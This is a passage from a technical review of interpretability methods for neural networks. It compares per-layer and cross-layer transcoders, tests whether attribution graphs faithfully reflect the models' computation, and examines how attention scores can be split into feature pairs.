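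One study of Pythia models found that most features could appear at many layers but were usually active at just one or a few on a given token. It measured how widely each feature's activation spread over the layers, using the variance of the layer number. For example, a feature that is active only at layer 3 on half of its tokens and only at layer 9 on the other half has a variance of 9 over all its tokens, but 0 on any one token. A typical feature's variance over all tokens was 54% to 88% of the variance for all features together. On a single token, its variance was only about 1% to 10% of its variance over all tokens.

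The drift that Lindsey and colleagues observed might explain this. If a concept's direction changes with depth, an SAE with fixed directions has to represent it with different features at different layers. Lawson and colleagues tried to correct for the drift by applying the tuned lens to each state first, but the overall result stayed the same. One linear map per layer may not be able to correct thousands of features that drift in different ways.

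They first considered joining all the layers' states into one long vector, which might suit cross-layer superposition better. They dropped the idea because a single set of activations can't show how a feature changes with depth. Attention can also change what a token's vector represents so much that describing all layers together may not make sense.

### Matching features after training

It takes less compute to train an SAE for each layer and look for similar features afterwards. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) compares each feature's decoder vector with those of SAEs for the previous layer's residual stream and for the current layer's MLP and attention outputs. A match only in the earlier stream suggests the feature persisted, and a match only in an MLP or attention output suggests it is new. If both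 match, the layer probably processed an existing feature. In Gemma 2 2B, the origins of features were most uncertain in the first six layers. After layer 18, fewer features were new and more came from the previous layer.

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, counted the features without a match in the next layer, requiring a cosine similarity of only 0.3:

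| Transition | GPT-2 small, no match | Gemma 2 2B, no match |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 to 1 | 86.8% | 82.8% |
| Layer 1 to 2 | 16.0% | 51.9% |
| Later layers | 30–40% | under 5% |

The strongest matches also tended to have similar meanings. In GPT-2, automated descriptions of these pairs had an average similarity of 0.68, compared with 0.16 for other pairs.

Features do not always persist from one layer to the next, though. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) reports that in a model of single-cell biology, only 2% to 3% of features matched one in the adjacent layer. Such figures depend partly on the SAEs. According to *Mechanistic Permutability* (2024), matching becomes harder when more than 100 features are active at once. A missing match may also result from differences between SAE training runs rather than a change in the network.

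Matching features by direction can also miss computations. In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the residual stream before and after one layer of Pythia-160M and on the output of that layer's MLP. They looked for cases where a feature from before the layer and an MLP output feature together predicted a feature after the layer. They then removed the MLP feature's contribution and measured how much the later feature changed.

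In 38,125 cases, the later feature changed by at least two standard deviations. In 88% of these, neither the earlier feature nor the MLP feature had a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more with the later one. The figure was 53.6% for Gemma 3 4B, where only the 30,000 most promising cases were tested. In a smaller experiment on Pythia, removing the earlier feature strongly reduced the MLP feature in 92% of the top pairs. The MLP seems to respond to the earlier feature by writing something new, which is a step in a computation.

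Two standard deviations may be a low threshold for features that are rarely active. If a feature has a value of 1 on 1% of tokens and 0 on the others, its standard deviation is about 0.1, so a change of 0.2 would count as strong. Still, the result is a good reason not to use the share of unmatched features to measure what per-layer surrogates miss. A per-layer transcoder can represent such a step directly.

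### Are repeated features real steps?

If the network amplifies a feature at several layers, each repeat of that feature is a step in its computation rather than clutter. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that a description with merged features probably has a different causal structure from the network's, but they think its simplicity could still make it the better choice.

Whether merging does any harm depends on what the layers read. Suppose three layers write 1, 0.5 and 0.75 units of a feature, for a total of 2.25. They might all work from the same inputs, as in the AND network. Or the second and third layers might each add half of what is already in the stream, since half of 1 is 0.5 and half of 1.5 is 0.75. To tell these cases apart, erase the feature from the stream just after the first layer:

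| | Normal total | Total after erasing |
|---|---|---|
| Layers work in parallel | 2.25 | 1.25 |
| Later layers amplify | 2.25 | 0 |
| Merged feature, read at the first layer | 2.25 | 1.25 |

The merged feature predicts correctly if the layers work in parallel, so merging is a harmless way to describe cross-layer superposition in the strict sense. If the layers amplify, the merged feature predicts incorrectly. Separate features can predict correctly in both cases, provided that each reads the same input as its MLP.

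The Copenhagen example may involve interaction between features as well as amplification. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the two kinds of feature then reinforced each other through several layers. The graph with merged features didn't show this. Ameisen and colleagues say that if the original model does the same, the merged account is mechanistically unfaithful. But the per-layer graph could be wrong. To check, one could suppress the Denmark features halfway through the original model and see whether the later Copenhagen features weaken.

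## Does letting features write to later layers recover what was missed?

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can represent a feature that several layers build together, because each of its features writes to the MLP outputs of its own layer and all later ones. CLTs make attribution graphs much shorter, but they can also leave out steps that the network takes.

### How a cross-layer transcoder is built

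A CLT has one encoder per layer, as a set of per-layer transcoders (PLTs) does. If $x_\ell$ is the input to MLP $\ell$, the features at that layer have the activations

$$f^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x_\ell\right).$$

The decoders are different. There is one for every pair of layers $k \le \ell$, and the estimate of MLP $\ell$'s output adds up what the features of all layers up to $\ell$ write to it:

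$$\hat{y}_\ell = \sum_{k \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to \ell}\, f^{k}.$$

Setting every decoder with $k < \ell$ to zero turns the CLT into a set of PLTs.

Ameisen and colleagues train all the layers together, with the loss

$$\sum_{\ell} \left\lVert y_\ell - \hat{y}_\ell \right\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell} \sum_i \tanh\left(c\, \lVert d_i^{\ell} \rVert\, f_i^{\ell}\right).$$

Here $y_\ell$ is the true MLP output, $c$ is a constant, and $d_i^{\ell}$ is all the decoder vectors of feature $i$ joined into one vector. The tanh again makes the penalty approximate a count of active features.

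This design suits the network that spreads its AND gates over four MLPs, because a single CLT feature can read $a$ and $b$ at the first layer and write 0.17, 0.42, 0.08 and 0.33 of the result to the four MLP outputs.

Repeated amplification also produces features that a CLT can merge. In many models, the norm of the residual stream grows with depth, as Ameisen and colleagues observe in their 18-layer model. Normalisation then shrinks everything in the stream, so a feature written early would fade unless later layers kept adding to it.

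### Shorter paths and higher scores

For that 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs and PLTs with up to 10 million features in total. The largest CLT had an L0 of 88 and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. Its replacement model chose the original's top token about half the time, and PLTs with the same number of features did worse. The test used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, to exclude easy ones, and attention ran normally.

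Two further scores measure how much of an attribution graph the features explain. Let $B$ be the influence matrix used for pruning. If $t$ is the output token and $E$ is the set of the prompt's token embeddings, *Cross-Layer TopK* gives the replacement score as

$$\text{replacement} = \sum_{e \in E} B_{t,e} .$$

Every influence on the output traces back to either an embedding or an error node. The replacement score is the share of influence that starts at the embeddings and so reaches the output only through features.

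The completeness score looks at one step at a time. Let $s_v$ be the share of node $v$'s input that doesn't come from error nodes. Then

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_v B_{t,v}\, s_v}{\sum_v B_{t,v}} ,$$

where the sums run over the features and the output token, which has a weight of 1. A graph can therefore get credit for explaining most of each important feature's input even if few complete paths are free of errors.

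Ameisen and colleagues give these values beside their example graphs, all built with 10 million features:

| | CLT | PLTs |
|---|---|---|
| Average path length | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Replacement score | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Completeness score | 0.80 | 0.78 |

The path lengths are for the graphs of the Copenhagen analogy, and the scores are for graphs of a sentence about interviewing patent examiners by telephone. Switching from PLTs to a CLT also improved the average scores over a larger set of prompts more than any other change did.

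Path length may explain why the replacement scores differ so much when the completeness scores are almost equal. Suppose every node on a path gets 20% of its input from error nodes. Completeness is then 0.80 however long the path is, but the share of influence that gets through without errors is $0.8^2 = 0.64$ for two steps and $0.8^4 = 0.41$ for four. The same calculation with the values in the table gives $0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60$ for the CLT and $0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$ for the PLTs, close to the actual replacement scores. This estimate is rough because the lengths and scores come from different prompts, but it suggests that the CLT's higher replacement score comes mostly from its shorter paths, and that its errors at each step are about as large as those of the PLTs. If the network itself takes the longer route, the CLT's graph is easier to read but less accurate.

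The scores also depend on how many features are active. *Cross-Layer TopK* compared several CLTs for Qwen3-8B on 100 prompts. A JumpReLU CLT left 32.2% of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained, compared with 27.6% for a TopK CLT that kept ten features per layer. The JumpReLU CLT still had the higher replacement score (0.589 to 0.577), apparently because it had 452 active features per token while the TopK CLT had 360.

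### Do interventions have the same effects?

To test the mechanism more directly, Ameisen and colleagues froze attention in both the original network and the local replacement model, made the same change to one token's state in each, and compared how the change spread. Some changes were in random directions, some were along features' encoder vectors, and some came from altering an earlier feature.

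One layer later, the two effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (an angle of 37 degrees) and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Agreement got worse with every further layer. The directions of the effects diverged gradually, but their sizes could become very wrong, especially with larger CLTs. The researchers suspect that the frozen normalisation divisors cause the size errors, since the original network can still rescale a state that has grown too large.

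PLTs and the CLT had broadly similar cosine similarities. The PLTs' squared error was lower one layer after the change, but in the largest set it then grew slightly faster than the CLT's. So the CLT had a large advantage in path length and replacement score, but no comparable advantage in the test that compares mechanisms.

Features that write to many layers also complicate interventions. Suppose a CLT feature writes to layers 2 and 3, but in the original network layer 3 writes its part only in response to layer 2. Adding the feature's vectors at both layers would count layer 3's part twice, once directly and once through layer 3's response. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this by computing the altered MLP outputs in advance and holding the MLPs at those values over a range of layers. But this overwrites any knock-on effects within the range, which are the effects most worth testing.

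Removing a single feature from a CLT often has no effect. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) reports that CLTs are so redundant that only about 185 features for Gemma 2 2B, and 255 for Llama 3.2 1B, had a nonzero effect when removed individually. The other features may still matter in combination, so this doesn't show that they are wrong, but it does make single-feature removal a poor way to check a CLT's graph.

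### Replacing the MLPs of image and protein models

Two 2026 studies compared CLTs and PLTs on tasks outside language and got different results. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues, 2026) used CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them with text descriptions. CLIP's image network has 12 layers and turns each patch of an image into a token. An extra summary token collects the information that CLIP uses for classification.

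They replaced the MLPs in all 12 layers, either for the summary token alone or for every token, and let errors carry forward. Both kinds of transcoder used TopK with 128 active features per layer. These are the percentages of images that the model classified correctly:

| Test set | Original | PLTs, summary token | CLT, summary token | PLTs, all tokens | CLT, all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
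| CIFAR-100 | 61.7 | 61.4 | 61.7 | 53.9 | 51.1 |
| COCO | 43.1 | 43.2 | 43.4 | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| ImageNet-100 | 80.4 | 80.5 | 80.9 | 70.1 | 68.9 |

The CLT did slightly better when it replaced only the summary token's MLPs, but slightly worse when it replaced the MLPs for all tokens. The first test is weak because attention can still bring the summary token correct information from the patches. The second test is harder, and the CLT's extra decoders didn't help there.

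Chatzoudis and colleagues still prefer CLTs because they split each output into contributions from earlier layers. For the last layer's output, removing the largest contribution lowered accuracy on ImageNet-100 from 80.5% to 74.9%, while keeping only the four largest gave 80.6%. This shows which parts of the CLT's reconstruction matter, but not that those layers of the original network computed them, since the original's last MLP computes its whole output itself.

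Tsui, Talreja and colleagues (2026), in *Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders*, found a clearer advantage for CLTs in ESM2-8M, a six-layer model of protein sequences. Their CLT and PLTs had 3,200 features per layer, 16 of them active on each token. They kept the original attention outputs, replaced all the MLPs with either the CLT or the PLTs, and trained small classifiers on the last MLP's output. For recognising protein families, the average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was 0.92 with the original output, 0.82 with the CLT's and 0.50 with the PLTs'. For predicting how mutations affect a protein's function, the rank correlation was 0.50 with the original output, 0.41 with the CLT's and 0.38 with the PLTs'.

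They also used features to design protein variants and scored them with a separate neural network. The CLT did better in 71% of the comparisons, but it received the original network's clean states, while the PLTs' inputs contained accumulated errors. When both had accumulated errors in their inputs, the CLT did better in 61%. This is weak evidence of a difference, because there were only 28 comparisons and each protein contributed four overlapping ones.

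The CLT also had 21 decoder matrices, compared with six for the PLTs, and about 2.3 times as many weights overall. The test probably also contributed to its large lead in recognising families, because the classifiers read only the last MLP's output. In the PLTs, only last-layer features write to that output, and their input contains the errors of the five earlier layers. The CLT's early features, which are computed before many errors have built up, can write to it directly. This improves the output whether or not the original network uses such a direct route.

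### A network whose second step disappears

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) tests the direct route in a network with known steps. The researchers set the weights of two MLPs by hand to compute

$$(a \text{ XOR } b) \text{ AND } (c \text{ XOR } d),$$

where every input is $+1$ or $-1$, and XOR means that exactly one of the pair is $+1$. The first MLP has four neurons:

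$$\begin{aligned} e &= \text{ReLU}(a - b - 1), & f &= \text{ReLU}(b - a - 1), \\ g &= \text{ReLU}(c - d - 1), & h &= \text{ReLU}(d - c - 1). \end{aligned}$$

The second MLP has a single neuron, which reads their results:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e + f + g + h - 1).$$

Each of the nine values has its own place in the residual stream.

For the input $a = 1$, $b = -1$, $c = -1$, $d = 1$, the first MLP computes $e = \text{ReLU}(1 + 1 - 1) = 1$ and $h = 1$, while $f$ and $g$ are 0. The second computes $i = \text{ReLU}(1 + 1 - 1) = 1$, so the answer is yes. If $c$ were 1, $h$ would be 0 and $i$ would be $\text{ReLU}(1 - 1) = 0$.

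The researchers trained a CLT and PLTs on all 16 possible inputs, with 32 features at each layer. Both reproduced the MLP outputs perfectly. The second PLT had features that read only $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, as the real neuron does, and were active only when the answer was yes. With enough pressure for sparsity, the CLT had no active features at the second layer on any input, and eight features at the first layer produced all of its output. Four each recognised one of the four inputs for which the answer is yes. The other four detected that one of the XORs was false and cancelled the corresponding results.

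A simplified version of one such feature has the encoder vector $(\tfrac14, -\tfrac14, -\tfrac14, \tfrac14)$ and a threshold of 0.75. Its score is 1 on the input above and at most 0.5 on any other, so it is active only on this input. One decoder vector can write $e = 1$ and $h = 1$ to the first MLP's output, and another can write $i = 1$ to the second's.

An intervention shows what is wrong with this. Erase $e$ from the stream between the two MLPs:

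| | $i$ normally | $i$ after erasing $e$ |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 1 | 0 |
| PLTs | 1 | 0 |
| CLT | 1 | 1 |

The real neuron now gets $0 + 1 - 1 = 0$. The CLT's prediction doesn't change, because it was already determined at the first layer.

### Why the loss rewards the shortcut

The shortcut is sparser. On the example input, a description that follows the network's own neurons has three active features, for $e$, $h$ and $i$, but the CLT can use just one.

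A feature's additional decoder vectors also add little to the sparsity penalty. Suppose a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of nine layers. The nine vectors joined into one have a length of $\sqrt{9} = 3$. If nine features each wrote one of these vectors instead, the lengths would add up to 9. Before the tanh is applied, the penalty for the single feature is therefore one third of the total for the nine.

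The tanh makes the difference larger. With $c = 1$ and an activation of 1, a feature that writes to a single layer has a penalty of $\tanh(1) \approx 0.76$, so nine have a total penalty of 6.85. The feature that writes to nine layers has a penalty of $\tanh(3) \approx 0.995$. Once a feature is strongly active, writing to more layers barely increases its penalty.

TopK training does not penalize decoder vectors. *Cross-Layer TopK* ranks features for selection by their activation multiplied by the length of their concatenated decoder vectors. At equal activation, the nine-layer feature scores 3 and the single-layer feature scores 1, so writing to many layers helps a feature get selected.

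This shortcut has a limit, because a shallow network usually needs many more units than a deep one to compute the same function. If the example had ten pairs, all of which had to differ, the original design would need 21 neurons, but a lookup table would need a feature for each of the $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ inputs for which the answer is yes. With 20 pairs, the lookup table would need over a million features, compared with 41 neurons for the original design. A CLT therefore can't skip every multi-step computation this way. But it only has to cover inputs that are common in its training text, and language is full of common phrases.

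### Signs of the same shortcut in language models

If CLTs of language models take this shortcut, more of their features should be active in early layers. The researchers trained a CLT and PLTs for GPT-2 small on 100 million tokens, with 10,000 features per layer. The PLTs had about the same number of active features (L0) in every layer, while the CLT often had more than three times as many in the first layer as in later ones.

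The pattern is less clear in Qwen3-8B. The main CLT in *Cross-Layer TopK* shares 360 active features freely among 36 layers. The last layer got an average of 0.90 and the third got 13.8, although the third layer is easy to reconstruct. This fits the idea that early features help reconstruct later layers. But the peak was 14.4 features at layer 16, and from layer 5 to layer 27 the number of features had a correlation of 0.85 with how hard each layer was to reconstruct. The JumpReLU CLT also peaked at layer 16. So at least in this model, the active features aren't concentrated in the first few layers.

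The XOR network paper also presents attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B, built from published transcoders. It adds up the positive edges into the most likely next token, layer by layer. With PLTs, the total grew roughly linearly with depth. With the CLT, nearly all of it came from layers 0 and 1.

This striking difference doesn't show that the CLT is wrong. The calculation assigns a CLT feature to the layer where it reads, so a feature that reads at layer 1 and writes to layer 20 counts as a layer 1 feature. If later layers just add to an early feature, a correct CLT would produce the same result. The two sets of transcoders also come from different groups and may differ in other ways.

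### Two accounts of a software licence

On one prompt, the two kinds of transcoder led to quite different explanations. Gemma 2 2B has memorised the text of the MIT licence, a short and very common software licence. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", it predicts "sell" with almost 100% probability.

In the PLT graph, two groups of features together produced this prediction. One raised the scores of all forms of the word, such as "sold" and "selling". The other was active on lists of present-tense verbs and raised the scores of verbs in that tense. A few direct connections from words specific to the licence seemed to supply the memorised part. On this account, the model applies general grammatical rules and adds a small correction from memorised text.

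The CLT graph also had a feature for forms of "sell" and one that was active on the commas in this list of verbs. Both got their input mainly from features in layers 0 and 1 that either identified single tokens or were almost always active. The researchers found no counterpart to the verb-list features, so in this graph the model appears to simply look the word up.

The researchers tested the verb-list features on 20 other texts that contained lists of present-tense verbs. The features were active in the expected place in 11 of these texts, and in none of 20 control texts. Steering the features in the negative direction made the model write "selling" instead of "sell". It had a similar effect on a licence the researchers had invented, making words such as "publishing" and "printing" more likely.

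This is good evidence that the features affect verb forms outside the memorised text, which the CLT's account leaves out. It is weaker evidence that the model computes them as a separate step when it recites the licence, because intervening on a direction can change the output even if the model normally produces that output another way. The features were also inactive on nine of the 20 lists, so "lists of present-tense verbs" may not be quite the right label.

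### Could the per-layer transcoders be wrong?

The XOR network has only 16 inputs, few enough to memorise, and the researchers acknowledge that such shortcuts may be impossible in larger models. They also acknowledge that there is no ground truth for real models. Gemma may reproduce the licence from a lookup table, in which case the PLTs show grammatical steps that Gemma does not perform.

An advantage of per-layer transcoders (PLTs) is that researchers can compare each feature with the neurons of its own layer, whereas a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) feature that writes to ten layers has no single layer to compare it with. Shabalin and Piotrowski made this comparison and found that many active PLT features are close copies of single neurons. But even a faithful copy of a neuron can be mislabelled, and PLTs also memorise common inputs.

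One reader of the work suggested a simpler explanation for the licence result, that this CLT may just lack a feature another CLT would have learned. The researchers replied that the loss encourages CLTs to leave out such features, so the gap wouldn't be an accident. Showing that the loss is responsible would take many prompts, not just one, and CLTs with different penalties.

Another disagreement is whether the shortcut matters if it always gives the right output. One reader cared about unfaithful circuits only where they lead to wrong predictions on unusual inputs, and suggested testing the XOR network on inputs other than $+1$ and $-1$. The simplified feature from above fails this test. If every input is multiplied by 0.8, the real network computes $e = h = 0.6$ and $i = 0.2$, but the feature's activation is 0.8, so it writes 0.8 for all three.

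The researchers don't accept that only prediction matters, because two methods can agree on every input and still differ. The erasing test separates the two positions less than it might seem. Researchers use attribution graphs to choose interventions, so even someone who wants only correct predictions should want them to be correct about interventions.

### Proposed remedies

The researchers think the most promising remedy is to penalise the sum of the lengths of a feature's decoder vectors. A feature that writes to nine layers would then count as 9 instead of 3, the same as nine features that each write to one layer. The 2024 crosscoder already used a sum of this kind.

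A reader who tried this while training CLTs for Qwen 3 models saw little change in how L0 was spread over the layers. Decoder lengths varied more, which made the constant $c$ harder to set. The tanh may explain why so little changed. In the earlier example, adding up the lengths raises the nine-layer feature's penalty only from $\tanh(3) \approx 0.995$ to $\tanh(9) \approx 1$, while nine separate features still have a total penalty of 6.85. Adding up the lengths would matter more with a penalty that doesn't level off. The reader's trial was informal, so the result doesn't rule the remedy out.

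Another proposal is to penalise large differences in L0 between layers. This would reduce the differences without addressing their cause, and it could make a CLT learn spurious features for a layer that does very little.

A third is to reward features whose activations follow the neurons of their own layer. Olah's Jacobian matching could serve a similar purpose. In the XOR network, a small increase in $e$ raises $i$ by the same amount when the answer is yes. A CLT with no active features at the second layer predicts no change, so a loss that compared these slopes would penalise it. But the same loss might also penalise features that correctly merge parallel work. If four layers each compute a quarter of a result from the same inputs, each layer's output has a slope with respect to its own input, and a feature that reads only at the first layer misses three of these slopes.

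The researchers did not systematically test any of their proposals. For now, they recommend looking for layers where the original model has active neurons but the CLT has no active features, and comparing CLT and PLT graphs for the same prompt. Where the graphs disagree, blocking what one layer passes to the next in the original model can show whether the missing step is real.

### What a CLT costs to train

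For a model with $L$ layers, a CLT needs $L(L+1)/2$ decoder matrices, while PLTs need only $L$. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers, so that is 666 matrices compared with 36. With 32,768 features per layer, the CLT's decoders have about 89 billion weights, more than ten times as many as Qwen3-8B itself.

Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B takes about 210 hours on one H100 GPU, and training one with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B takes about 3,800. They found that CLTs matched or outperformed PLTs with the same training compute, depending on the measure, because a CLT needs far fewer features to reach a given level of performance. But these measures include the graph scores that reward short paths, so they may overstate the CLT's value for finding the network's actual steps.

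Skipping the inactive features during decoding avoids much of the computation. This made each training step 2.9 times faster in *Cross-Layer TopK*, where the number of active features is fixed in advance. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open library for training CLTs, supports JumpReLU, which lets that number vary. The library therefore has to monitor L0 and switch to the faster method once few enough features are active.

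Limiting how many layers each feature can write to would reduce both the computation required and the opportunities for shortcuts. In an 80-layer model, letting each feature write to only five layers cuts the number of decoder matrices from 3,240 to about 400. Features in the first layer could then no longer write directly to the last, but features would have to be repeated every few layers to follow a long amplification chain. Shortcuts within the five layers would still be possible, and the one in the XOR network needs only two layers.

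## What stays unexplained when attention is not replaced?

Attribution graphs freeze attention whether they are built from per-layer or cross-layer transcoders, so neither kind explains why information came from one token and not another.

### The two halves of an attention head

An attention head has two separate jobs and separate weights for each. Its query-key (QK) circuit sets how strongly one token attends to another, and its output-value (OV) circuit sets what the head then carries across. For a token at position $q$ (the query) and one at position $k \le q$ (the key), the QK circuit computes a score, and a softmax turns the scores for all positions into weights. Leaving out a scaling constant,

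$$s_{qk} = x_q^\top W_{QK}\, x_k, \qquad w_{qk} = \frac{e^{s_{qk}}}{\sum_{k' \le q} e^{s_{qk'}}} .$$

The OV circuit then adds $\sum_k w_{qk} W_{OV}\, x_k$ to the stream at position $q$.

The OV circuit is linear when the attention weights are held constant, so a graph can include it exactly. The QK circuit is not linear because it multiplies two vectors, and the softmax makes each attention weight depend on the scores of all the other positions. A feature can affect the output when a head carries it or when it changes where a head attends, and the graph records only the first effect.

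Ameisen and colleagues suspect an effect of the second kind in their graph for an acronym completion. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the model continues with "DAG". The word "National" has very little influence in the graph, and they think it mainly affects attention.

### Aunt Sally

In other cases, Ameisen and colleagues found that frozen attention made their graphs essentially useless. One of their examples is the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". Small attention-only models complete such text with an induction circuit, which uses two heads in different layers:

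1. At "Sally", a head in an earlier layer attends to the token before it and writes a mark into the stream that means "the previous token was Aunt".
2. At the second "Aunt", a head in a later layer matches the current token with that mark, attends to "Sally" and carries the name over as the prediction.

The graph for Haiku has direct edges from "Sally" features to the output and to features for saying "Sally". The graph explains the copying but not the match that led to it. Ameisen and colleagues concede that older methods could explain the match, so their graphs might be a step backwards in this respect.

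Here is what goes wrong, with invented numbers. Suppose the text also mentions Bob, and only the two names have scores high enough to matter. With the mark in place, the scores are 3 for "Sally" and 0 for "Bob". Without it, both are 0. The later head adds 2 to the output score of "Sally", multiplied by the attention weight:

| | Weight on "Sally" | Added to the score of "Sally" |
|---|---|---|
| Normal run | 0.95 | 1.9 |
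| Mark erased, original network | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| Mark erased, graph with frozen attention | 0.95 | 1.9 |

Better MLP surrogates wouldn't correct the last row, because the mark acts on the later head's weights.

The mark may still pass through an MLP on the way. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) traced an induction circuit by replacing the signal along one connection at a time with its average value. The signals for the queries, keys and values ran mainly through the first MLP, although an induction circuit doesn't need an MLP. A transcoder for that MLP may well have a feature for the mark, but the graph would have no edge for the feature's effect on attention.

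### Why the answer was B

The second example is a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku answers "B". In the graph, the answer comes from the token "B" and from a feature active on the text after "(B)". The graph shows that the model copied the letter, but not how it picked that letter over the other two.

Ameisen and colleagues had to investigate by hand how the model answers multiple-choice questions. They found three features that seemed to be active on the correct option, and interventions showed that these features were crucial to the answer. They guessed that the last token attends to whichever option has these features and copies its letter. But the model could instead use some shared tag to tie each letter to its option, and the graph didn't show which account was right.

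### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added the missing half four months later. The score $s_{qk}$ is linear in each of its two vectors. If both vectors are sums of features, the score is therefore a sum over pairs, with one feature from each token:

$$s_{qk} = \sum_i \sum_j f_i\, g_j \left(d_i^\top W_{QK}\, d_j\right) + \text{terms for biases and errors}.$$

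$f_i$ and $g_j$ are the feature activations on the query and key tokens, and $d_i$ and $d_j$ are the features' decoder vectors. If an "Aunt" feature has an activation of 2, a "previous token was Aunt" feature has one of 1.5, and the factor in brackets is 0.8, the pair adds 2 × 1.5 × 0.8 = 2.4 to the score.

The number of feature pairs grows with the square of the number of active features per token. If each token has 100 active features, every head has 10,000 feature pairs for each pair of positions. For the last token of a 20-token prompt, a layer with 32 heads would have 6.4 million. Researchers therefore need to know which heads matter before they look at any feature pairs.

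Kamath and colleagues split each edge between two features into one contribution per attention head, which they call head loadings. This is hard with transcoders, including cross-layer transcoders, because an edge can span many layers and the information can pass through a chain of heads. In a model with 12 heads per layer, there are $13^{10}$ possible chains (one of the 12 heads or none at each layer), or about 138 billion, between two features ten layers apart.

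Kamath and colleagues avoid the chains by using SAEs of the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers. But this puts the real MLPs back between the features, which restores the nonlinearity that transcoders were meant to remove.

For "Aunt Sally", the method found both steps of the induction circuit. The heads that carried "Sally" to the second "Aunt" had high scores for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles in particular. The heads that earlier carried "Aunt" to "Sally" matched first names with titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr.". This is more specific than the usual description, in which the earlier head attends to the previous token. However, Kamath and colleagues didn't examine the effect of word order, which must matter if a text has several aunts.

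They tested the account by removing the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the key side of the important heads, leaving what those heads carried unchanged. Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested common names for aunts instead. This required intervening on roughly 3% to 10% of the heads. They think it took that many because later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending. Their evidence is that fewer than half as many heads were enough when they froze the other heads' attention.

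For the multiple-choice question, the pairs supported the earlier guess. The important heads tended to attend to "correct answer" features in any context, and more strongly when the context called for a multiple-choice answer. Weakening these features on option B and adding them to A or C changed the answer accordingly. But the method didn't fully explain how the model identified 1945 as correct, because error nodes hid the inputs from the question to the "correct answer" features.

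### A comparison made by the attention scores

The multiple-choice heads only retrieve a result that other parts of the model have computed. In another case, the heads seem to compute the result themselves. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that the model recalls the colour of bananas and then compares it with the stated colour, as they had expected.

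One group of heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two fitted together, and another group did so when they didn't. The first group's output activated a feature for plausible properties, and the second group's activated a feature for statements that don't fit. Both groups carried fairly generic features of the noun, so the features alone did not clearly explain the different answers. The answers differed because different heads attended. A graph with frozen attention would miss this comparison between colour and noun even if its features were perfect.

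Replacing "yellow" with "red" on the query side of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also distinguished "18+5=23" from "18+6=23", apparently by matching the second number with a feature for numbers five apart. Again, there were no clear signs that the model had computed the sum first. This is good evidence that these comparisons happen inside attention, but Kamath and colleagues don't yet know how many kinds of property these heads can check.

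A list of pairs explains an attention score, but the attention weight also depends on the scores at other positions. In the invented example, raising Bob's score from 0 to 3 lowers the weight on "Sally" from 0.95 to 0.5 without changing any pair that involves "Sally". Researchers can inspect the pairs at every position, but they still have to find by hand which other positions matter.

Other methods reduce the number of parts to compare or avoid trained features. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) divides the space in which a head compares tokens into a few readable subspaces and attributes the attention scores to them. It did this in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 4B, for mechanisms earlier work had already identified. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* presents ACC++, which looks for the low-dimensional signals that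 cause a head to attend from one token to another. ACC++ needs only one run of the original network. Like VPD, which also splits attention's own weights, it doesn't need a surrogate for the layer.

### One function spread over several heads

Explaining heads one at a time assumes that each head is a sensible unit. Heads may instead be in attention superposition, with one function spread over several heads and several functions sharing one head. A single head's scores could then be misleading, because they would mix the requirements of unrelated functions.

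Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues tested multi-token transcoders in *Progress on Attention*, a set of preliminary notes from Anthropic. Unlike features in an ordinary transcoder, each feature in these can move between tokens, using its own weighted mix of the attention patterns of the layer's real heads. When they limited each feature to a single head, the surrogate usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. The features also became harder to interpret, and more of them linked tokens that seemed unrelated.

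They also found signs of sharing between layers. An SAE trained on what the heads of layers 4 and 10 read from the residual stream needed about half as many active features as two separate SAEs with the same error. This doesn't necessarily mean the layers work together, since a joint SAE also saves a feature whenever one persists in the stream from layer 4 to layer 10. The researchers chose these layers for their induction heads, which were the clearest in the model, so other pairs may share less.

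Multi-token transcoders use the network's own attention patterns, so they can't explain those patterns. Jermyn and colleagues tried to explain them by learning matched features, in which query feature $i$ interacts only with key feature $i$. This avoids the quadratic number of query-key feature pairs. However many features they allowed, about a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of what the surrogate computed, and it struggled to match the real patterns. They suspect that one query direction and one key direction per feature are too few. Induction gives some reason to think so, since one head may need to match many different tokens to the positions right after their earlier occurrences.

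### Low-rank sparse attention

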